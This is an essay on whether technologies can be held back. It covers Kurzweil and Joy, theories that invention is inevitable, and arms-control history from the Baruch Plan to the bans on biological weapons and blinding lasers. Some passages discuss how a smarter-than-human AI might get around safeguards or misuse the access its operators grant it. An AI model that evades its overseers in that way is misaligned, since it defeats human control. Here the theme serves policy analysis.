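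Later events have weakened parts of this argument. In 2017 Russian military hackers aimed a program called NotPetya at Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, doing damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. If computers and networks were worth a tenth of the world's output that year, or roughly $8 trillion, then a tenth of 1 per cent of their benefit was $8 billion, less than the damage from this one attack. Three months before the attack, Microsoft had published a fix for one of the flaws that NotPetya used, but many organisations had not installed it. Kurzweil also believed in 2005 that most virus writers would hold back if they expected to kill people. Since then, extortion gangs have repeatedly shut down hospitals' computers, knowing that a hospital can't wait long for its records. But the internet still works, and its benefits exceed the damage many times over,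 which was Kurzweil's main point.

By 2026 AI was helping both attackers and defenders. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the owner fix it or an attacker exploit it. Who gains depends largely on who gets the model first and how quickly fixes reach users. Anthropic's checks on who may use Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's limits on its cyber model can give defenders a head start, which fits Kurzweil's idea of a race. But these companies rely on restricting access, whereas Kurzweil credited the success against computer viruses to knowledge that was open to every programmer.

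Kurzweil had already abandoned that principle for biology. In October 2005 the American health department published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 50 million people. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called this "extremely foolish". They wanted particular findings published, such as a mutation that may help to explain why the virus was so deadly, but the full sequence shown only to scientists who gave security assurances. They also called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

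Kurzweil had come to accept limits on what scientists publish. Joy, who had written five years earlier that defences against engineered organisms would come too late, was now asking for a crash programme to build them. Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, reports that Joy wanted to limit access to dangerous information and technologies, which is a narrower aim than limiting the search for knowledge. According to Singularity Weblog's *Bill Joy At TED*, he said in a later talk that people cannot pick the future but can steer it. For pathogens, the two had little left to dispute about granularity, because a genome sequence is a small, definite thing to withhold, and virologists can do much of their work without publishing it.

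### Why AI was an exception

Kurzweil found nothing as specific to withhold in AI. In 2005 he wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control" and that safeguards such as the broadcast architecture would not work for strong AI, meaning AI at human level and beyond. He thought a greater intelligence would always find a way around the safeguards of a lesser one. He proposed keeping development open and fostering liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, hoping that AI would absorb those values. He admitted that this was vague and not foolproof.

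"Always" is too strong, because even a program cleverer than its operators can't run without electricity. But a barrier is weak if it depends on people the program can persuade or on software whose flaws it can find, and the barriers around an AI system with millions of customers depend on both. Companies that keep their models closed have already built something like the broadcast architecture, since customers never receive the model file. Customers therefore can't copy the model, but it can still misuse any access its operators have given it.

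Kurzweil's account implies that people have to guide AI mostly before strong AI exists, while they can still choose what to build and what to reward in training. After that, he expects no technical measure to keep it under control. This is hard to reconcile with his wish to continue development, because Joy's argument is strongest for a technology that nobody can control once it exists. Kurzweil rejects Joy's conclusion mainly because he believes that strong AI will come anyway and that a ban would drive it underground. If he is wrong about both, his view of control is a reason to delay strong AI.

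### The letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter proposing such a delay. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he had not signed. He thought the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical. He also saw a coordination problem, because those who paused might fall far behind companies or nations that did not. He believed a "more tailored" approach could meet the signers' concerns without harming research in medicine, education and renewable energy.

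The drafters could have fixed the vagueness by limiting the compute used in a training run, which a company can estimate in advance. Such a limit would be clear, though somebody might later find a way to train a more dangerous model with the same compute. Kurzweil had written in 2005 that "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" might sometimes be necessary, and he gave the geneticists' pause of the 1970s as an example.

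His letter doesn't explain what the tailored approach would be. He says he helped write ethical principles for AI at a conference in 2017, but he doesn't name a rule that would address the signers' concerns. Any such rule could also run into the coordination problem he raises. A company that spends four months testing a model for dangerous abilities may fall four months behind a rival that skips the tests. Unless the tailored rule burdens companies very little, it needs rivals to cooperate, just as a pause does.

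## Does invention follow a course that nobody chooses?

Kurzweil believed that strong AI would come whatever anyone decided, and many people have believed the same of technology in general. This belief can mean three things. One is that inventions come in a fixed order, as the lens had to come before the telescope. Another is that every possible invention arrives eventually. The strongest is that each arrives at a date nobody can change by much.

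If inventions had fixed dates, they would also have a fixed order and would all arrive eventually. But inventions could have a fixed order, or be certain to arrive eventually, without having fixed dates. A society could also make inventions in a fixed order and stop at any point. Showing that nobody can stop a technology for good requires showing that it will arrive eventually, while showing that nobody can even delay it requires showing that its date is fixed. A fixed order would mostly be a problem for people who want to guide technology, because they could never develop protection first if the dangerous technology always had to precede it.

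### Five inventors of the steamboat

Most of the evidence for inevitability comes from inventions that several people made independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 of them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly reports in *Progression of the Inevitable* that the two sociologists searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men, including Robert Fulton, had a claim to having invented the steamboat. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Kelly (2010) quotes their question in *What Technology Wants*, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

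The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 cases of multiple discovery by 1961, and he came to think that it was the discoveries made only once that needed explaining. His paper *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* calls discovery "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Governments and funders have a great deal of influence over how many investigators work on a problem.

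Striking examples of multiple invention don't show how common it is. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) therefore examined the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. For each, he looked for other people who had described a workable version, made a serious attempt, or succeeded. He found at least one such person for 105 of the inventions, and in 72 cases at least two efforts succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries, unknown to each other, discovered stainless steel. Judging independence took some guesswork. Thomas Hancock, for example, apparently began work on vulcanised rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. The legal scholar Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, says that two or more teams independently invented almost all significant new technologies. Potter's count doesn't support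 so broad a claim, since he found no second effort for 85 of the inventions.

Simultaneous discovery is much rarer for ordinary ideas. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies in which two groups reached the same scientific result about 2–3% of the time. If an abandoned idea has that chance each year of occurring to somebody else, probably nobody will publish it within twenty years. But important problems attract more researchers. In structural biology, the most popular cluster of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If the yearly chance is 10%, the probability that nobody succeeds within twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that science would still make its main advances without any one researcher, but would lose many smaller ones.

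The same arithmetic separates eventual arrival from a fixed date. If somebody makes a discovery with a constant probability $p$ each year, the probability that nobody has made it after $n$ years is

$$(1-p)^n,$$

which shrinks towards zero for any $p$ above zero. The discovery is certain to come in the end. But at $p = 0.10$ the average wait is 10 years, and at $p = 0.01$ it is 100. A restriction that cut the yearly chance by nine tenths would leave the discovery just as inevitable and postpone it by about 90 years.

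Nobody can rerun history to see whether the same inventions turn up, but wars have sometimes split researchers into groups that could hardly read each other's work. Clancy describes a study of paper titles that shows the two sides' research growing less alike with each year of the First World War. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that Americans neglected. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis got Soviet help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Yet it is far from clear that American mathematics improved much overall once the two groups could talk, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important results. This fits Clancy's view that chance affects the details of technology more than its main course.

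### One road or many

The economist Robert Heilbroner gave the classic argument for a fixed order in "Do Machines Make History?" (1967). Karl Marx had written that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords, and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Heilbroner argued that the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill. He pointed to simultaneous invention, the absence of great leaps ahead of existing knowledge, and experts' ability to forecast technology reasonably well. Besides knowledge, inventors need the means to build what they design. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769 but could not make a good one until John Wilkinson had built a machine that bored cylinders accurately.

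Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism held for a particular period, when capitalism had unleashed technical change but the agencies that might control it were still rudimentary. On that view, technology determines the course of history when there are no institutions to direct it, and a society that built them could end that determinism.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more careful about dates. His technological completion conjecture, from "The Future of Humanity" (2009), holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He writes of capabilities because several technologies may provide the same one, as aeroplanes and airships both let people fly. He accepts that funding choices can affect when a capability arrives. He also says the conjecture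 could be false if research continued in general but nobody ever developed some particular technology. A permanent ban on one field would be such a case, so anyone who cites the conjecture against a ban needs a separate reason to think the ban would eventually fail.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) offer such a reason in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley and argue that barriers "will only delay the inevitable". Besides the usual cases of simultaneous invention, they cite civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the people he met had irrigation, currency, the number zero and a tax bureaucracy, although their ancestors had lived apart from his for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has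 only one efficient solution. They concede that governments can constrain a technology that has good substitutes, but believe that nobody can forgo one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

The Aztecs also supply the best-known counterexample. Luke Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that they put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed carts and wheelbarrows. Maas, in *No True Scotland*, accepts that recent societies teach us more, but he objects to dismissing surprising cases just because they are old. I think the Aztec case is evidence against the idea that every society with the same problem finds the same answer, but it is weaker evidence about societies that can see what their rivals have invented.

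Drago also complains that a claim of eventual arrival can't be falsified. A determinist can point out that Mexico City has wheels today, and can say of any missing technology that it hasn't come yet. Barnett and colleagues say this about human cloning. They think it is too recent, and its benefits too slow to arrive, for it to prove anything. They may be right, but then cloning isn't yet evidence for their view either. Jan Kulveit, another critic, objects that they assume humanity will always be as badly coordinated as it is now.

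Mechanize's founders describe invention as a "tech tree", a diagram in which each technology unlocks others. According to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, the idea goes back to a 1980 board game, *Civilization*, and became popular through Sid Meier's video game of 1991, for which Meier reportedly threw his tree together after only cursory research. Players of that game spend much of their time deciding which branch to research next. Prerequisites still leave them a lot of freedom. Take two lines of work with five inventions each, where every invention requires only the previous one in its own line. A society can complete the ten inventions in

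$$\binom{10}{5} = 252$$

different orders. The telescope has to wait for the lens, but it does not have to wait for the plough.

### The bicycle, ammonia and video games

In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle to argue that social groups decide what counts as a good design. The pedals of the high-wheeled bicycle turned its front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. The bicycle was fast, but it threw people over the handlebars. Athletic young men enjoyed the risk, while many women and older riders saw it as unusable. When air-filled tyres appeared in the late 1880s, their makers sold them as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders with air tyres began to win. Nearly everyone settled on the low, chain-driven "safety" bicycle only in the 1890s.

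Pinch and Bijker show that engineers alone did not determine the bicycle's design, and that for some years there was no single problem for it to solve. Still, the safety bicycle prevailed in many countries. Their example is good evidence that invention does not follow a single course, but because nobody was trying to prevent bicycles, it provides little evidence about whether people can stop a technology.

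The historian Thomas Hughes proposed a middle position called technological momentum. People can shape a young technology fairly easily, but it becomes harder to redirect as it gains factories, trained staff and investors. Before the First World War, the German company BASF learned to make ammonia under very high pressure. After the war it had costly equipment and specialised engineers that needed new work, and it used them to make wood alcohol and then petrol from coal. This petrol could not compete with petrol from oil, and in December 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, accepted a price guarantee for it from the Nazi government. Managers chose each step, but each choice made the next one harder to refuse. If Hughes is right, the same restriction is far harder to impose after an industry has grown up than before.

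AI has a similar history. In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Neural networks, the method behind today's models, need enormous numbers of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time. Researchers had the main techniques by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to them, and much of the funding went to programs that followed hand-written rules. Engineers then developed graphics chips for video games, and these happened to suit the arithmetic that neural networks need. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did comparable work with two cores and four graphics chips.

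So AI took its present form partly because teenagers wanted better-looking games. This counts against the view that its course was fixed, but it gives Joy little support, because nobody chose that outcome. To defend restraint, one needs cases in which people foresaw a technology and deliberately influenced whether or when it came.

### Two slow inventions

Grace argues that economic forces are weaker than determinists suppose, since the world pursues few of the technologies it could. Some are worthless, like a machine that spreads caviar on roads. She adds that an AI system likely to destroy its makers is worthless too, because there is no profit in building it. This argument holds only if the makers believe in the danger, and Grace recognises that they might be wrong about it or care more about a chance of scientific success.

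Penicillin is a harder case for determinists, because its value was enormous. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and people had seen similar effects many times in earlier centuries. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Yet according to Grace, nobody made a serious attempt to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

The qualifier "serious" is needed because a London group under Harold Raistrick did try to purify penicillin in the early 1930s, but gave up when it proved unstable. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain later took up the work at Oxford. In May 1940 their team infected eight mice with streptococci and gave penicillin to four. By the next morning, the four untreated mice were dead and the treated ones were alive. The team grew the mould in vessels that included bedpans, so they had hardly been waiting for better equipment. The change was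 partly in outlook. In 1935 German researchers had published results on Prontosil, a drug that cured bacterial infections inside the body, and such cures no longer seemed far-fetched. Of Merton's conditions, the one about attention seems to have been missing earlier.

The flying shuttle took much longer to appear. A weaver makes cloth by passing a shuttle, which carries the cross-thread, through a gap between the lengthwise threads. Before 1733 weavers threw it by hand, and a cloth wider than a person's reach usually needed two of them. John Kay put the shuttle on a track, so that one weaver could knock it across by jerking a cord. He needed wood, string and leather, but no new science. The device works best on a loom with foot pedals, which reached Europe around the eleventh century, so the usual figure of five thousand years may overstate the delay. Even so, anyone could have thought of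 it during the roughly seven centuries before Kay. Europeans had printing presses and telescopes before the flying shuttle, which depends on neither.

Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes a project in which Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate how early each of many inventions could have come. By these estimates, most came soon after they became possible, but the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late. A language model's judgement about what people could have built in 1750 is shaky evidence. "Soon" can also mean about fifteen years, since the project estimates that the aeroplane became feasible in the late 1880s and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. That lag is small on a scale of centuries, but it would be a very long delay for a government that wants time to prepare defences.

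Nobody was holding back penicillin or the flying shuttle, but their histories show that a large unmet need does not by itself determine when an invention arrives. If neglect alone can delay penicillin by a decade, it is hard to believe that a deliberate restriction could never delay a technology for as long.

### What the inventors had permission to do

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray brought separate designs for a telephone to the American patent office. If Bell had fallen ill that winter, Americans would probably have had telephones at about the same time. Multiple discovery shows that no single inventor was necessary. A scientist who resigns in the hope of preventing a technology should take seriously the possibility that others will invent it anyway, as the earlier example of the twenty laboratories suggested.

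Ogburn and Thomas's list proves much less about a rule that binds all the inventors, as with Kurzweil's competing software firms. If Congress had outlawed private telephones in 1875, the ban would have hindered both Bell and Gray, but not inventors abroad. Crawford (2022) explains that an invention needs a market as well as technical possibility. Most of the inventors on the list had both, and their societies let them work. The list also couldn't include a device that everyone had agreed to do without, because it would have no inventors to count.

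Barnett and colleagues would answer that governments don't agree to do without anything important, and they cite nuclear weapons. That may be so, but it is an argument about rivalry between states, and more examples of simultaneous patents would not strengthen it. Barnett and colleagues also say that the remaining choice is whether to hasten automation, so they are consistent in recruiting engineers for it, although Drago thinks an inevitable project shouldn't need help. But if recruits can bring the date forward, engineers can also delay it by refusing to join, a consequence of their own concession about delay that Barnett and colleagues don't address.

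Believing that a technology is inevitable can change what people build. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) notes that scholars now mostly think society shapes technology, while politicians and engineers talk about AI as an outside force acting on us. It also describes the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction was almost certainly near and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The letter helped start the American bomb project that Joy took as a warning, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build a bomb.

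## When have states held back weapons they could have built?

Governments have given up some weapons they could have built and kept others in few hands, even though weapons should be the hardest technology to hold back. A state without a weapon may lose a war to a state that has it. Governments' first attempt to hold back the atomic bomb failed completely.

### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. A State Department committee asked a small group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer how countries could use nuclear energy without arming themselves. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the group did not think inspections would be enough. It proposed that an international authority own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant. This proposal became the Acheson–Lilienthal report that Joy cited. Even people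 who know the physics cannot make a bomb without uranium, and people then believed the ore was rare, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). The authority's plants would be spread across several countries so that, if the scheme collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil, no single country would be far ahead.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it harsher. The version he read to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, so the Soviet Union could not have blocked its own punishment. Soviet officials would have had to open their uranium deposits to a survey at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries destroying all their atomic bombs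 within three months of signing up. Each country would punish its own violators. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Baruch wanted to learn the state of Soviet research and the size of Soviet uranium deposits, the only two secrets the Soviet Union had to bargain with, before deciding whether to go ahead with a deal.

On 31 December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. According to the Department of Energy, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

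Neither government had been bargaining very seriously. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 American officials were also negotiating mainly for propaganda. Many of them felt no hurry, and joked that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

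Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed Soviet military secrets to the only country with atomic bombs, and redrafting the plan could not have changed that. The plan soon became even less workable because uranium turned out to be fairly common, and by the 1950s nobody could hope to own all the mines.

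Still, a negotiation between one country with the bomb and another racing to get it is a poor guide to what two equally armed rivals might accept. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that a later treaty succeeded because the superpowers had by then become vulnerable to each other. Both also wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

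### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

The later treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, took effect in 1970. It lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but they promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any, and they get access to civil nuclear technology. The treaty now has 191 parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a weaker successor to the authority Oppenheimer's group had wanted, checks compliance. Its inspectors measure the uranium and plutonium at a country's declared sites, compare the results with the operators' accounts, and leave cameras and seals behind.

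In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. In 1975 there were at most seven, counting India, which had tested a device the year before, and Israel, which has never admitted having the bomb. In 2026 there are nine. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and attached the condition "unless we are successful", so his figure was partly a warning, and the gap between fifteen and seven doesn't measure what the treaty achieved.

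The abandoned programmes are better evidence. In Verfassungsblog, Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. If each of today's nine nuclear states accounts for one of them, the other 22 to 29 (71% to 76%) left no arsenal. But the count includes programmes that states only considered, and a government that paid for a study and lost interest gave up far less than South Africa, which secretly built six bombs and took them apart around 1990. By then its troops had left the war in Angola, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. Some historians suspect that the white government also did not want to leave the bombs to its successors. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and inspectors then checked its old production records against the uranium it had left.

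Other countries stopped earlier. Swedish engineers had most of what they needed for a bomb by the mid-1960s, but their government kept postponing the decision until the idea lost its support. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. The Americans threatened to reconsider the whole alliance, and in 1975 South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and cancelled its order for a French plant that could have extracted plutonium. In Taiwan, a senior nuclear official who had been passing information to the CIA defected in 1988, and the United States made the government shut down a research reactor. Sweden's restraint was largely its own choice, but South Korea and Taiwan depended on an ally that could punish them and had no intention of giving up its own nuclear weapons.

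Some treaty members cheated. During the 1980s, Iraqi engineers worked on enriching uranium at undeclared sites while inspectors visited the declared ones. The inspectors discovered this work only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, broke its commitments, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons, never joined. The treaty permits the other five nuclear states to have them. More's description of non-proliferation as a failure is right for anyone living near North Korea, but it's hard to call the policy a simple failure when several dozen countries could afford the weapon and only nine have it.

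Nobody knows how many of the others would have stayed unarmed without a treaty. Sweden had nearly decided against building a bomb before it signed, and many rich countries had an American promise of protection, which gave them much of the security that a bomb of their own would have. Maas warns that historians often can't tell whether a government gave up a weapon because of its dangers or because it thought the project was too expensive. He also thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that nobody built usually get little attention.

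Iran is now the most serious test. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites to stop proliferation. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) judges that the attacks undermined that aim by ending continuous monitoring. A second war followed in February 2026. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that Iran told the agency in November that inspections could not restart under threat of attack. The agency believes that Iran has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reports that Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerics who appoint the supreme leader, has called on the authorities to consider leaving the treaty. According to the Russian magazine Profile, members of parliament have registered bills to leave it. Even if Iran stays,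 other governments may notice that nuclear-armed states bombed a country without nuclear weapons.

### Limiting the owners and limiting the weapon

The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts which states may have nuclear weapons much more firmly than it restricts the arsenals of those that may. By the usual estimates, the world had some 38,000 warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. Nearly all of the increase was in the Soviet Union, which the treaty allowed to have nuclear weapons. The total then fell as the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their arsenals. SIPRI estimates that 12,187 warheads remained in January 2026.

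That decline may soon reverse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, and China's, with about 620 warheads, is growing fastest.

Powerful states find it easier to accept a limit on the spread of weapons, because it requires little of them and protects their lead. Other states resent it for the same reason. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final text. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* blames a quarrel between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation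 on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers, which resisted serious talk of disarmament. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the five powers afterwards that they were wrong to expect everyone else to keep a bargain they were not keeping themselves.

Anyone who cites the treaty as a precedent therefore needs to say which danger they mean. The treaty is encouraging if the danger is that too many actors will acquire a weapon, but it does much less about dangers that come from the strongest states. Those states have occasionally refrained from building a particular kind of bomb. Maas mentions Edward Teller's idea for a 10-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which was never built. But giving it up was easy because no army had a target that required such a powerful weapon.

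### Biological weapons

A limit on the weapon itself applies to everyone, and the ban on biological weapons is the most ambitious example. The United States had been making them since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them without asking for anything in return, and three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. His advisers had concluded that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that inventing such weapons would mainly arm poorer enemies, an argument that later impressed Joy. The army destroyed its stockpile, and part of its main laboratory became a cancer research centre.

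The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins except in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. The rule depends on purpose because laboratories need dangerous germs to make vaccines. Checking a purpose is much harder than counting missiles, and the negotiators provided no inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

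The Soviet Union signed and ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, then enlarged its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly developed civilian medicines, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for years some Western scientists, including Matthew Meselson, found that believable. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

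Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered an end to the work. British and American teams visited some of the civilian sites, but the Russian military never opened its own. The American State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans had only hidden their programme. If so, the lack of inspections both let the Soviet Union cheat and left the United States unable to prove that it had stopped. Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s drafting a system of inspections. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets from drug companies and its own defensive research. The Soviet Union had raised a similar objection to Baruch's plan.

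Inspectors can make a large difference, as the record on chemical weapons shows. A separate convention, in force since 1997, lets them visit, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining. But investigators established its guilt during the country's civil war, whereas the Soviet biological programme ran for more than fifteen years before a defector exposed it.

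The Biological Weapons Convention had 190 parties by the end of 2025 but still had no inspectors. According to SIPRI, procedural disputes that year blocked a report on strengthening the convention. The United States has invited other countries to join a project that would use AI to help verify compliance, but it is hard to see how software would get access to a laboratory that its owner wants to hide.

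The convention did not stop the Soviet Union, then the second most powerful country in the world, from building biological weapons. It may have worked better elsewhere, since few other governments are known to have built large programmes, and the United States did not restart its own after learning of the Soviet one. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* offers a less flattering explanation for this restraint: major powers have never clearly restricted a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Nixon had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The Soviet Union had them too but built biological weapons anyway, so a substitute evidently makes restraint easier but does not guarantee it.

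### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, engineers in several countries could build a portable laser that would permanently blind a soldier at a distance. The US Army was testing one that fitted on a rifle. In 1995 a Chinese state company was offering another for sale and mentioned eye injury as a use in its advertising.

Sweden and Switzerland had been asking for a ban on blinding laser weapons since 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross brought together eye specialists, military officers and lawyers to study what the weapons would do. It argued that the suffering would be out of all proportion to the military gain because doctors can't repair a burnt retina, whereas many other wounds heal. The Pentagon opposed a ban for years, then changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled its rifle-mounted laser soon afterwards. In October, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to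 ban blinding laser weapons, and the ban took effect in 1998.

States agreed to ban blinding lasers before any army had equipped its troops with them, so there were no large factories to close and no units to retrain. That fits Hughes's idea that a technology is easier to redirect while it is young. But the ban is narrow, covering only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness in people using their ordinary eyesight. Armies may still use lasers to dazzle people temporarily, to measure distances even if the beam can hurt the eye, and to attack cameras and gunsights. The exception for gunsights means that an officer could blind a gunner deliberately and claim to have been aiming at the sight.

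Nobody inspects for compliance with the ban on blinding lasers. There have been occasional accusations, but no sign that any army has used the weapons on a large scale. China joined the ban in 1998 and reportedly stopped making its model. Armies in 2026 are fielding far more powerful lasers to shoot down drones. These could also blind people, but they are legal as long as blinding is not one of their intended functions.

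The ban on blinding laser weapons succeeded, but it only required governments to give up a cruel weapon they had little need for. An army that can see a soldier well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. The ban is therefore better evidence that states can act early than that they will give up weapons they need.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths copied them quickly, and within a few decades armies in the country's civil wars were using thousands of them. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese then returned to the sword, and that no other people had given up an advanced weapon in this way. In his account, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, began licensing gunmaking in 1607 and ordered fewer and fewer guns. The warrior class welcomed this, because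 a peasant with a gun could kill a trained swordsman. Perrin offered this history as proof that people can give up a technology they have already adopted.

The "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban" that Maas lists in Verfassungsblog never happened, though the story has spread widely. Perrin himself described a slow cutback with no formal abolition, and historians of Japan think even that is exaggerated. David Howell, in "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009), showed that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them to drive wild boar and deer from their crops. The shogunate ordered a survey of village guns in 1687. Officials registered the guns, restricted some to firing blanks, and confiscated others, though villagers kept some hidden. The lords kept guns in their armouries throughout the period.

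Guns did stop improving in Japan. European armies switched from the matchlock, which ignites its powder with a smouldering cord, to the flintlock around 1700, while the Japanese mostly kept the matchlock. The most likely reason is peace. After the shogunate crushed a large rebellion in 1638, it fought no major war for two centuries and had no armed rival to keep up with. It also tightly restricted contact with foreigners. Peasants showed restraint in using guns as well, generally leaving them at home when they rose in protest.

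This arrangement lasted until American warships arrived in 1853. Japanese lords soon bought and made modern rifles, and they fought a civil war with them in 1868. Japan today has a modern army and strict gun licensing for civilians. The Tokugawa case therefore supports a smaller claim than Perrin's: a government without serious rivals can license a weapon and let it stagnate for a very long time.

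### The Hague declarations of 1899

In the summer of 1899, many of the great powers, despite their rivalries, signed declarations at a peace conference in The Hague against dropping explosives from balloons and firing shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. The declarations restricted only the use of these weapons in war, so governments could still develop and make them. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) explains that governments did not try to control the spread of military technologies in peacetime until the arrival of nuclear weapons.

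The promise about bombing lasted five years. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, had asked for the time limit because balloons might become steerable and accurate enough to shorten battles. By 1907, when a second conference renewed the promise, airships could be steered and aeroplanes had flown. Germany, France and Russia did not sign. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and German airships were bombing British towns by 1915. Governments had readily given up bombing when nobody could do it well. They have not returned to a general ban, and SIPRI notes that no binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones.

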